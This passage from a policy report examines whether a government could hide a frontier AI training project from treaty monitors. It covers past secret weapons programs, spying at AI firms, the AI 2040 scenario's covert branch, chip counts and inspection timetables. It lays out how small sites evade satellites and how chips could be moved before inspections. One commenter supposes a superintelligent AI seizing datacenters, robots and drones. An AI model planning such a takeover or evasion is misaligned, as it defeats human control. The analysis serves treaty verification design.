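The chance of a leak would be about 8% for the 85 core contributors and about 71% for a group as large as Gemini's 1,254 contributors.

The one-in-1,000 rate could easily be wrong for AI. Most of the Manhattan Project's spies volunteered because they believed in communism, and perhaps few researchers today feel such loyalty to a rival state. The rate also leaves out unidentified spies. OSTI says several are still known only by code names.

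Two countries can have very unequal access to each other's secrets. According to OSTI, hundreds of Americans gave information to the Soviet Union, while neither the American nor the British secret service had a single agent in Moscow during the war. A treaty that relied on spying could therefore give one side much better evidence than the other.

### How did other secret weapons programs come to light?

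| Program | What the state hid | People involved | Time out of public view | What revealed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet biological weapons | Germ weapons work, in breach of a treaty | Tens of thousands | About 14 years under the treaty | A defector, ten years after a suspicious accident |
| Iraq before 1991 | Uranium enrichment and bomb design | Several thousand or more | About 9 years | Defeat in war, inspections and a defector |
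| Natanz, Iran | An enrichment plant, partly underground | No reliable figure | About 2 years | An exile group |
| Fordow, Iran | An enrichment plant inside a mountain | No reliable figure | About 3 years | Western intelligence agencies |
| Al-Kibar, Syria | A nuclear reactor | No reliable figure | About 6 years | Intelligence, including photographs from inside |
| China's missile silos | Two large fields of silos | No reliable figure | Between a few months and about a year | Commercial satellite images |

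The Soviet case is the most troubling for a treaty, because so many people kept the secret for so long. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program behind Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization for drugs and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. In 1994 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

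Iraq hid its nuclear program partly at a site that inspectors already visited. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, but did not look in the other buildings. According to the US Air Force's official survey of the 1991 Gulf War, the list of bombing targets included two nuclear sites when the war began. UN inspectors later found more than 20. A defector told them about the enrichment equipment, and they photographed trucks carrying some of it away.

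The dates for the Iranian plants are when the public learned of them, and other governments may have known earlier. An exile opposition group announced the Natanz site in August 2002, but American intelligence may already have known about it. The United States, Britain and France had watched Fordow for some time before they revealed it in September 2009, a few days after Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second plant.

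At al-Kibar, Syria hid the shape of a nuclear reactor behind plain walls and a roof, and cooled it with water from the Euphrates. American officials said in 2008 that they had seen the building in satellite images but had needed other information to be sure what it was. Photographs taken inside showed the reactor. Israel bombed the building in September 2007, and the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it had very likely been a reactor.

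Private analysts found the Chinese silos in 2021 using images from Planet, a company that photographs all of the world's land every day. The US military probably knew already, according to Good Authority, a political science site. China may have wanted outsiders to see the silos. Some analysts think it planned to move a smaller number of missiles among them, so that an attacker wouldn't know which silos to hit. If so, the discovery is weak evidence that satellites can find something a state wants to hide.

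### What does this record suggest about AI?

Six of these seven programs, including the Manhattan Project, stayed out of public view for at least two years, about as long as it takes to build a large datacenter and train one model in it. In the Soviet Union, tens of thousands of people worked for 14 years without a decisive leak. A large workforce therefore doesn't guarantee quick exposure, especially in a closed society where people struggle to contact foreigners.

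Monitors have probably done worse than the known record suggests, because that record leaves out any program that nobody has discovered. South Africa's nuclear weapons program came close to being left out. The country built six atomic bombs and dismantled them before President F. W. de Klerk revealed them in 1993. Other governments had suspected a weapons program since 1977, when a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert, but they had no public confirmation that the bombs existed.

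People often supplied the proof when other evidence had only raised suspicion. The anthrax deaths suggested a Soviet weapons program, and Pasechnik could describe it. Satellites photographed the outside of al-Kibar, but not the reactor inside. The Chinese silos are an exception because their shape and regular spacing made them recognizable from above. Satellite images can also identify an ordinary datacenter, but they can't show what it is used for.

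AI projects also differ from these programs in ways that could help or hurt a cheater. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes AI research as harder to detect than past weapons programs, because only the chips and datacenters leave much of a physical trace. An AI project doesn't release anthrax or need uranium, and its engineers can get the same training as those at lawful companies. But the example cluster needs more equipment from a few traceable suppliers than a germ weapons laboratory does. The Soviet case is therefore a better guide to hiding the purpose of a known site than to hiding a building full of chips.

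### Have foreign spies already entered American AI companies?

*America's Superintelligence Project*, which the consulting firm Gladstone AI published in April 2025, claims that all the leading American AI companies are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party has spies or other secret access there. It advises the US government to assume that China knows every algorithmic secret these companies have.

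Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists, but it doesn't name the sources of its most serious claims, so outsiders can't check them. A former defense official judged that China had severely penetrated all the companies. A researcher said colleagues joked that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. Company insiders said foreign states were regularly stealing AI models.

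The public cases that Gladstone AI cites are better evidence, but they support a narrower claim. A former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets and passed them to Chinese companies. Chinese hackers targeted OpenAI employees with fraudulent emails, and state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft key that gave them access to customers' data. These cases show that China tries to steal American technology and sometimes succeeds, but not that it has sources inside every leading AI company, let alone that it knows all their secrets.

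The report's authors told TIME that the unredacted version had circulated in the White House (*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). The White House didn't comment, so this doesn't confirm the claims.

Even if only the weaker claim is true, a secret American project could be harder to hide, because it would probably recruit from these companies. Any spies there might be among the recruits or notice which colleagues had left. American agencies would not necessarily have the same access to a Chinese project.

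Gladstone AI wants a national project to investigate employees' families and travel, monitor their communications, and inspect their personal phones. It also recommends building new sites far from cities, where foreign agents would have more trouble eavesdropping. After Edward Snowden leaked National Security Agency secrets in 2013, the agency began requiring two people to approve sensitive actions and using software to look for unusual behavior, according to AI Frontiers.

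Vetting researchers and moving them to a remote site would make a leak less likely, but it would slow the project and could attract attention. A standard government background check can take months or years. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, and many of them could be hard for an American project to clear. The policy researcher Dean Ball expects engineers to join a startup rather than live in rural North Dakota. If hundreds of well-known researchers did move to a remote site, their absence would be a clue that the project existed.

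### Would AI shrink the circle of people who know?

As AI takes over more coding and research, a project could employ far fewer people. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes that the risk of a leak rises with the number of people who know. If automation cut the 287 people in the GPT-4 example to 30, and one person in 1,000 were still a spy, the chance of at least one spy would fall from 25% to about 3%. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a few executives or officials could gain exclusive control of the most advanced capabilities.

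Automation would do less to hide a new building. Baker and colleagues expect people to remain as leaders, overseers, and staff who build and maintain datacenters. Builders, technicians and suppliers are most of the people counted in the estimate for the example cluster, and AI that writes code doesn't replace them. Robots might eventually replace them, but someone would have to supply and maintain the robots.

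Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them, as human whistleblowers would. A state could remove this behavior, but the people who removed it would then know about the violation. A small, trusted team might be able to do it, especially if the state had its own model to start from. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that AI systems that do research are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers, although monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and ethical objections.

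Automation therefore helps most when the datacenter is declared and only its purpose is secret. The building, chips and maintenance staff are already there for lawful work, and only the people who direct the AI need to know the real purpose. A few dozen people might be able to keep that secret for the months a training run takes.

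## How much could a hidden project achieve?

A government that hid its chips and kept everyone involved quiet would still have far less compute than the leading companies. Its progress would depend on how much the shortage of compute slowed its research and how quickly the amount of compute needed to train a dangerous model fell.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) includes the most detailed model of a hidden project. It presents its year-by-year scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the main story, Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In one branch, China cheats by building a secret project under a hydroelectric dam.

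### How much compute would the project have?

The branch gives the secret project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, five times the example cluster. At the start of 2029, the scenario's world has about 200 million, and roughly half of them do AI research and development:

**500,000 ÷ 200 million = 0.25% of the world's compute**

**100 million ÷ 500,000 = 200 times as much compute in open AI research**

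A project of this size is plausible because it would need less computing power than Epoch AI estimates has been smuggled to China (a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents). However, many different owners hold those chips.

The AI Futures Project also estimated how much AI compute China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating, if China began a year before the deal and both sides acted competently. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the 80% confidence range as 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. The 98.5% tracing estimate, which leaves 1.5% untraced, is close to the pessimistic end of this range. The same reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the team replied that this figure does not yet account for detection. The secret project in the branch has only a third as much compute as the median estimate.

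### Why would it take more than ten years?

In the scenario, the pause takes full effect in early 2030. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that the secret project then seems to need until 2043 to match top human experts and until 2044 to reach superintelligence. By the reader's account, superintelligence arrives in 2031 in Plan D, a branch where the companies keep racing. The reader asked why the project needs more than ten years to do one year of work.

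The team answered that compute drives progress and the project has very little of it. More compute lets researchers train larger models and run more experiments. Once AI systems do the research themselves, more compute also lets a project run more copies of them.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the researcher Tom Davidson, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate of the size of this effect. Ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, about five times faster. Because 10^0.7 is about 5, this is roughly:

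**relative speed = (relative compute)^0.7**

In the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the team says a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal. By the rule above, it would work about 11 times more slowly (30^0.7), so one year of work would take about 11 years. This is close to the branch's dates and to the "north of a decade" estimate that Astral Codex Ten reports.

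The result is sensitive to both the branch's compute and the compute it is compared with. If the factor of 30 means that a single company has 30 times the branch's 500,000 H100-equivalents, that company would have 15 million. The table applies the rule to this company and to all open AI research combined.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of the 2029 total | Years to match one year of all open AI research | Years to match one year at a company with 15 million |
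| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 77 | 21 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 41 | 11 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 19 | 5 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 12 | 3 |

The last column is probably the fairer comparison, because competing companies repeat much of each other's work. On that basis, a project with the team's median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents could finish in about five years instead of 11. But the rule applies to the period when AI does most of the research. Before then, progress depends more on human researchers, so a shortage of compute might slow the project less.

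### How confident are the authors?

The team estimates around a 10% chance that a secret project would match top human experts before 2040 without being detected. It considers the deal much more fragile. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the team's estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The team also gives Plan A only a 3–15% chance of happening.

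The team also thinks its analysis of secret projects would be easy to improve. Its scenario starts the deal a year before AI can do all of an AI company's coding. The team says secret projects become much more worrying if the deal starts when AI reaches that milestone or later. A cheater would then have better models to begin with. AI already writes most of the leading companies' code, so negotiators may not have much time.

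A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog thinks a secret Chinese project is much more likely than 10%, because the deal would slow the United States, so China would benefit from signing and cheating even if its project failed. This incentive is a good reason to expect an attempt, but it would not make the project faster or harder to find.

### Could leaked algorithms close the gap?

Plan A requires companies to publish their research. This reduces the incentive to race for secret breakthroughs, but it also gives a hidden project access to everyone else's ideas. Plan A accepts this drawback, which is one of its main reasons for favoring progress from more compute over progress from better algorithms. An algorithm fits in a single file, so it is much easier to get to a hidden datacenter than a million chips.

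Forethought suggests the opposite approach, in which governments stop adding chips but allow slow improvements in software. It acknowledges that the software would probably leak to secret projects. To limit the damage, companies could favor methods that work only with a lot of compute, or tailor their software so closely to their own chips that it runs badly on others.

Publication creates another problem if governments ban some of the published methods, because, as Forethought points out, a cheater could start using every banned method almost immediately. The cheater might not need to train a model from scratch. One commenter on *AI 2040* worries that new techniques could make existing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, dangerously capable.

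The paper therefore relies on regulators to slow the discovery of new algorithms. One author said on a podcast that the main part of the slowdown "does in fact need to come from the regulatory side". Another commenter doubts that regulators could slow progress by more than a factor of two. In the commenter's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its model subtly smarter, and its rivals copy the method before understaffed regulators agree on what it does.

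An entirely new kind of algorithm would be a more extreme case. The reader who quoted the 1.5 million figure assumes that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of one H100. If someone discovered how to run a brain-like AI that efficiently, the hidden chips could run more than a million copies. The AI Futures Project replied that sudden improvements using far less compute than the leading models have been rare. People have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, which suggests that the problem is hard. This is a reasonable argument that such a discovery is unlikely, but more people and AI systems are looking for one than ever before.

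### Would the chips last?

A commenter on *AI 2040* objects that most AI chips break after about five years, which would badly hurt a project that could not get new ones. Interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run imply a pessimistic failure rate of about 17% a year. At that rate, 500,000 chips would fall to about 200,000 after five years and 80,000 after ten.

The total amount of work the chips could ever do would also have a limit:

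**1 ÷ −ln(0.83) ≈ 5.4 years of work by the full cluster**

A project that needed 11 years of work from its original cluster could therefore never finish. At a failure rate of 5% a year, the limit would be 19.5 years of work, and the project could finish in about 16 years.

The project could replace failed chips with stored spares or newly smuggled ones. Storing spares would mean hiding more chips at the start, and continued smuggling would give monitors more chances to find the project. Better algorithms could also make up for lost chips. If 17% of chips failed each year, the algorithms would need to become about 20% more efficient each year to offset the loss.

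### When would a hidden lead be worth most?

In Plan A, governments let companies develop AI at about the level of top human experts by the mid-2030s and then pause there. A secret project that reached this level in 2043 would have AI that everyone else had been using for years, and it could run far fewer copies of it. The project would gain a real advantage only by going on to superintelligence.

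Under a complete shutdown, which *AI 2040* calls Plan S, even a modest advance could put a hidden project ahead. A member of the AI Futures Project imagines a project with 100,000 hidden chips. By 2040, while governments are still arguing about how to restart AI development, the project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient and is a few years from fully automating AI research. Superintelligence might follow within a few more years. The team member thinks such a project would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain one under a shutdown, and is unsure how that situation would turn out.

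The commenter who raised the problem of chips breaking disagrees, and favors destroying the chip factories and many of the existing chips. They argue that Plan A is more vulnerable because it creates something worth seizing. A secret project with the smartest AI could plan how to take over a few percent of the huge open datacenters, then use their chips to control an existing economy of robots and drones. Without those datacenters, robots and drones, the same AI would first have to build factories, and other governments would notice.

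Forethought's figures show how much faster the open chips could make an intelligence explosion. In Plan A, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040:

| If the deal breaks down in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Time for one year of progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | about two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | about 600 times | less than a day |

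A commenter on the forum version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects to these speeds because some steps take a fixed time however much compute a project has. If an experiment takes a week, extra chips cannot speed it up. To make a year of progress in a day, the AI would have to avoid almost every such delay on its first attempt. The table is therefore better read as an upper limit, although even a tenfold speed-up would give other governments little time to respond.

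These figures also suggest that secret use of declared chips could become a bigger problem than hidden chips. A 100-fold increase from 200 million H100-equivalents gives 20 billion. 0.1% of that is 20 million, or 40 times the secret project's compute in the Chinese branch. In Plan A, monitors inside the open datacenters would therefore have to detect misuse of even a very small share of the compute.

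### How fast is the need for compute falling?

The amount of compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls as researchers find better algorithms and training data. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that it falls about sixfold a year. At that pace, a hundredfold fall takes:

**log 100 ÷ log 6 ≈ 2.6 years**

The example run of 10^26 FLOP takes 100,000 H100s about a month. The table shows what a project would need to train an equally capable model in the same time with the same chips if the trend continued.

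| Date | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2026 | 10^26 | 100,000 | about 150 MW |
| December 2027 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 17,000 | about 25 MW |
| December 2028 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2,800 | about 4 MW |
| Mid-2029 | 10^24 | 1,000 | about 1.5 MW |

After about 18 months, the site would fall below 10 MW, roughly the smallest size that outsiders can usually find with satellites. By mid-2029 it could use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital.

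Such a project would only reproduce a 2026 model. If AI companies kept advancing, the project would be far behind them. Under a treaty that stopped development at the 2026 level, it would have what everyone was already allowed to have and would need more compute or better algorithms to go further.

The sixfold trend seriously challenges the estimate that a secret project would need more than ten years. After 2.6 years at that pace, 500,000 H100-equivalents could train a model that would originally have needed 50 million, which is half of all the compute in open AI research at the start of 2029. If regulators halved the pace, to one sixfold gain every two years, the project would still reach that point in about five years. The long delay in *AI 2040* therefore depends on slowing algorithmic progress by much more than a factor of two, or on most of the gains being useless to a small project.

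Astral Codex Ten expects the deal to weaken eventually, as training a dangerous AI comes to require less computing power. Once a university-sized cluster is enough, anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. The blog thinks governments should get what they want from the deal within a few decades, before this happens. If the computing power required keeps falling at the recent pace, they would have much less time.

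### Why does the final run understate the need?

Recent evidence suggests that leading models need less compute than outsiders thought. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. He adds that in recent years better algorithms have improved capabilities more than extra compute has.

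A project with 500,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could complete 10^26 FLOP in about six days. Developing a model like Claude would take longer, because researchers try out designs, data mixtures and training methods on smaller models before the final run. Some large runs also fail, and researchers have to restart or abandon them. Reinforcement learning also needs tasks that developers have tested, often by having earlier models attempt them many times.

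DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI has estimated that final training runs of released models used a minority of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Although final runs are smaller than people assumed, Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Suppose experiments and failed runs together take nine times as much compute as the final run. A model whose final run takes 10^26 FLOP would then need 10^27 FLOP in total. The example cluster of 100,000 H100s would take ten months instead of one, and a site with 10,000 would take more than eight years. The factor of nine is only an illustration, and the real figure depends heavily on what the project's researchers already know.

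A hidden project that copies a published method can skip many of the experiments. It could also start from stolen or open-weight models and avoid much of the original training. But a project trying to surpass every existing model has no proven method to copy, so it has to run its own experiments, including the ones that fail. The size of the final training run is therefore a fairly good guide to how easily a hidden project could catch up, but it understates the difficulty of getting ahead.

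### Would efficiency gains continue in a small, isolated project?

The sixfold trend comes from an industry in which many companies run huge numbers of experiments and learn from each other. A hidden project would have fewer chips for experiments and probably fewer researchers. If everyone else had stopped working or stopped publishing, it would also have few new ideas to borrow.

Some improvements may not work on a small scale. One commenter on *AI 2040* says, without giving a source, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If a small project progressed at only a tenth of the usual rate, taking ten years instead of one to become six times as efficient, its efficiency would grow by about 20% a year.

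| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years for a hundredfold fall in the compute needed |
| --- | --- |
| 6 times | 2.6 |
| 3 times | 4.2 |
| 2 times | 6.6 |
| 1.2 times | 25 |

The AI Futures Project's example of 100,000 hidden chips also assumes slow progress, with a gain of 10 to 100 times over ten years, or only about 1.3 to 1.6 times a year. With 17% of its chips failing each year, the project would end the decade with about 1.6 times its starting effective compute at the lower rate and about 16 times at the higher rate.

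AI could make isolation less of a disadvantage. A hidden project could use AIs as researchers, although the chips running them would be unavailable for experiments. The AI Futures Project thinks a secret project would struggle to use the more capable legal AIs for this work, because monitors would watch what people asked them to do. Models copied before the treaty would have no such monitoring.

Nobody has measured how fast algorithms improve in a small project that has lost access to the rest of the field. Chinese developers work with less compute than American ones, but they can read foreign papers and study foreign models, so their progress probably overstates what an isolated project could do. A better test would be to give a research team a fixed cluster and no new publications for a year, then measure how much less compute it needed than at the start to train an equally good model.

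## How would a treaty look for hidden compute?

If the compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling, treaty monitors will have to look for smaller and smaller sites. Neither the United States nor China has yet agreed to let foreign inspectors look for training sites.

### Does any agreement limit AI training?

None of the main AI agreements that governments had signed or proposed by early December 2026 limits how much compute a developer can use.

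In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and to set up a channel for handling serious incidents. It was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). One government could use the incident channel to ask about a suspicious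 building, but nothing announced so far would require the other to let anyone inside.

Britain has proposed a "Manchester Compact", which it hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
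- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these sets a compute threshold or mentions undeclared datacenters. Independent experts can only check developers they know about, so the compact would do little against a covert project unless governments added a way to search for one. The details could change, because Britain's AI Security Institute planned to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs the United States and China to take part.

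Two older European measures don't fill the gap. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights and democracy lets countries exempt national security work. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A company that crosses it has to notify regulators and manage the model's risks, but it can keep training.

### What would monitors have to do?

Researchers have written much more detailed plans. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight of them and divided the work of enforcement into three tasks:

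1. Make sure that nobody uses monitored chips to break the agreement.
2. Make sure that every new chip goes to a monitored site.
3. Find the existing chips that nobody declared.

They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the compute threshold falls. Monitors can watch each known chip separately, so monitoring remains possible even when a violation takes fewer chips. If monitors can't tell what a site is computing, they can have its power cut. They can also track new chips from a handful of factories, however small the order, and stop production if tracking fails. But a smaller hidden site looks more like an ordinary building, and there are more buildings of that size to check.

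This argument covers only technical feasibility. Cutting a site's power would stop a forbidden training run, but a government that lost its AI services this way might leave the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out the graphics chips in ordinary computers, and they acknowledge that a cheater who needs fewer chips could more easily steal them in transit.

They find that existing plans pay more attention to controlling monitored chips than to tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. Going by their tables, the average plan has seven methods for the first task and about four for each of the others. The gap is partly due to their counting challenge inspections as a way of controlling known sites. Inspectors would also need these short-notice visits for undeclared sites, and moving that one method would change the averages to about six for known chips and four and a half for hidden ones.

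A more serious gap is that none of the eight plans examines how well its methods would work as the threshold falls. Two of them, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, have no entries under finding hidden chips, although the first includes challenge inspections. Both would ban training runs above a specific size.

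### How do the main designs treat undeclared sites?

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues listed ten verification methods and sorted them by how much cooperation they need. Monitors can use satellites, customs data or whistleblowers with little or no help from the suspected country, but they need its permission to enter a datacenter. This distinction is useful for finding hidden compute because a cheating country would cooperate as little as possible.

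Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, so that a cheater who defeats one still has to get past the others. The three technical layers are security features inside chips, taps on network cables, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. The technical layers work only on chips that monitors have already found, so a cheater with a hidden site has to get past only the other three.

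| Design | How monitors would find undeclared sites | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wasil and colleagues | Satellites, energy use, customs and financial data, whistleblowers | An early list of methods, not a full plan |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews and spying, with satellites as a supplement | Half the layers need chips that monitors already know about |
| Scher and Thiergart | The widest range, including ground vibration and researchers' job changes | A catalog of up to a hundred measures, not a complete agreement |
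| Harack and colleagues | Satellites, aircraft, electricity records, whistleblowers, interviews | Aircraft and electricity records usually need the host's cooperation |
| Scher and colleagues | Compulsory reporting, then a search by intelligence agencies and police | Very low limits leave many small sites to find |
| Plan A | Chip companies' customer records, with monitors inside the giant datacenters | Sales records may not lead to smuggled chips |

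Harack and colleagues' plan is *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the only one of the eight plans that would move chips into monitored facilities. This would make it much easier to prove that a hidden site is illegal, because finding a large cluster outside those facilities would be enough. If owners could keep chips anywhere, inspectors who found an unlisted cluster would still have to establish what it was doing.

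The draft also assumes that the United States and China will not trust each other or an international body. The two countries would be the first members of a council that runs the agreement, and each could keep using its own spies and satellites to check the other.

### How would monitors investigate one suspected site?

The closest existing model for a challenge inspection is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. It lets any member demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. An AI treaty with similar rules might work as follows.

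A freight clerk might tell a foreign embassy that 1,250 servers, each with eight H100s, have gone to a building that is not on the host country's list of declared facilities. Monitors would first compare the tip with the chip count. If about 10,000 chips were missing from the host country's records, the tip would become more credible, but smuggled chips might leave no gap in those records.

The monitors then order satellite images. The site would use about 15 MW, so analysts look for cooling towers and a substation, and check older images to see when these structures appeared. Thermal images could show whether the equipment is running. The images might fit either a datacenter or a cryptocurrency mine.

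Next, the accusing government asks the host for an explanation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host has ten days to reply. The accuser has to decide how much to reveal, because even the date of the delivery could expose the clerk who gave the tip. It can share commercial satellite images openly, so they are useful even when the tip is better evidence.

If the host says the building is a cryptocurrency mine and the accuser doesn't believe it, the accuser can demand an inspection. The chemical weapons rules require at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and the executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, instead requires 30 of 51 council members to approve an inspection. If an AI treaty run by two countries required both to approve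 each inspection, the accused country could always block it.

The host can then argue about which buildings the inspectors may enter, but it has to give them some access within 108 hours of their arrival. Once inside, they look for AI chips, check serial numbers against the sales records and compare the equipment with the site's power use. Inspectors could distinguish an AI data center from most cryptocurrency mines, because most mines use chips that can only mine cryptocurrency.

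Finally, the treaty's council rules on what the inspectors found. If the building contains a large undeclared cluster, the host has broken the agreement. If the host refuses entry, the council should probably treat that as a violation, since a cheater would otherwise refuse every time. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify what should follow a violation. Scher and colleagues propose sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disrupting the project.

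The chemical weapons timetable is too slow for AI chips:

**10 days to explain + 0.5 days' notice + 4.5 days to get inside = 15 days**

A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so all 1,250 servers weigh about 160 tonnes and would fit on ten large trucks. If two people needed half an hour to remove each server, 50 people could clear the building in just over a day. An accuser can cut the wait to about five days by skipping the request for an explanation, but that still leaves enough time to move the servers. The International Atomic Energy Agency's stronger inspection agreements would be a better model because they require only 24 hours' notice in most cases.

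Moving the chips would still leave some evidence. Satellites might photograph the trucks, as inspectors on the ground did in Iraq, and the host would have to explain an empty hall with 15 MW of power and cooling equipment.

Governments may also hesitate to demand challenge inspections. No member demanded one in the first 27 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, probably because a failed accusation is embarrassing and invites one in return. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by giving each side a yearly quota of routine inspections, which wouldn't imply an accusation. The United States and Russia allowed each other 18 a year.

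### What thresholds have researchers proposed?

Four of the eight plans set a limit on training. One of them is *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues.

| Plan | Ban above (FLOP) | Approval, licensing or monitoring above (FLOP) | Limit on processing speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | Monitoring from 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Not specified | Not specified |
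| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Ban above about 10,000 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Ban above about 100,000 H100s |

The two bans on computing speed have thresholds of 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second. The table converts these to numbers of H100s, assuming each chip performs roughly 10^15 operations per second.

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and they consider setting it too high far worse than setting it too low. Their ban would cover repeating the training of models that are already public, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They set an even lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model, because improving a capable model takes less compute than training one from scratch.

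### How small a site would monitors have to find?

At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 10^21 FLOP in a month. The number of chips needed to reach a threshold in that time is therefore:

**H100s for a one-month run = threshold in FLOP ÷ 10^21**

| Threshold (FLOP) | H100s for one month | Power | Could satellites find the site? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 1,000 | about 1.5 MW | They may miss it |
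| 10^25 | 10,000 | about 15 MW | Usually, if nobody hides it |
| 10^26 | 100,000 | about 150 MW | Very probably, and it is difficult to hide |
| 10^27 | 1 million | about 1.5 GW | Almost certainly |

Someone violating the treaty could reach 10^25 FLOP in ten months with 1,000 H100s, so even that threshold is hard to enforce with satellites alone.

A lower threshold would therefore prohibit more training but be harder to enforce. A ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP is the easiest to enforce, but Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26. Developers could still train models like these and better ones. A ban at 10^24 would prohibit such models, but a cheater could break it with 1,000 chips costing about $50 million.

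The dilemma gets worse over time. If algorithmic efficiency keeps improving at its recent pace, by mid-2029 developers could legally train the equivalent of a leading 2026 model while staying just below the strictest limit in these plans. Governments could keep lowering the limit to prevent this, but monitors would then have to find smaller and smaller sites.

Counting chips helps, but it can't enforce a low threshold alone. To rule out a one-month run of 10^24 FLOP by counting, monitors would have to lose track of fewer than 1,000 of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025:

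**1,000 ÷ 20 million = 0.005%**

The AI Futures Project expects monitors to trace 98.5% of chips, which would leave about 300,000 missing. If one cheater had all of them in one place, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten days. The missing chips would probably have many owners, but monitors couldn't tell that from the count alone.

One partial solution is to slow algorithmic progress, which is why Scher and colleagues would also ban some AI research. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question how much such bans could slow the fall in the threshold.

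A treaty could limit the size of clusters as well as the size of training runs. Monitors can see a cluster's buildings and power lines, but not the number of operations in a run. *A Narrow Path* proposes limiting a cluster's computing speed to roughly that of 10,000 H100s, the smallest site that outsiders can usually find. A cluster at that limit would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so in practice the speed limit would restrict training more than the limit on run size. The speed limit would still have to fall as chips and algorithms improve.

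### Would inspections be a cover for spying?

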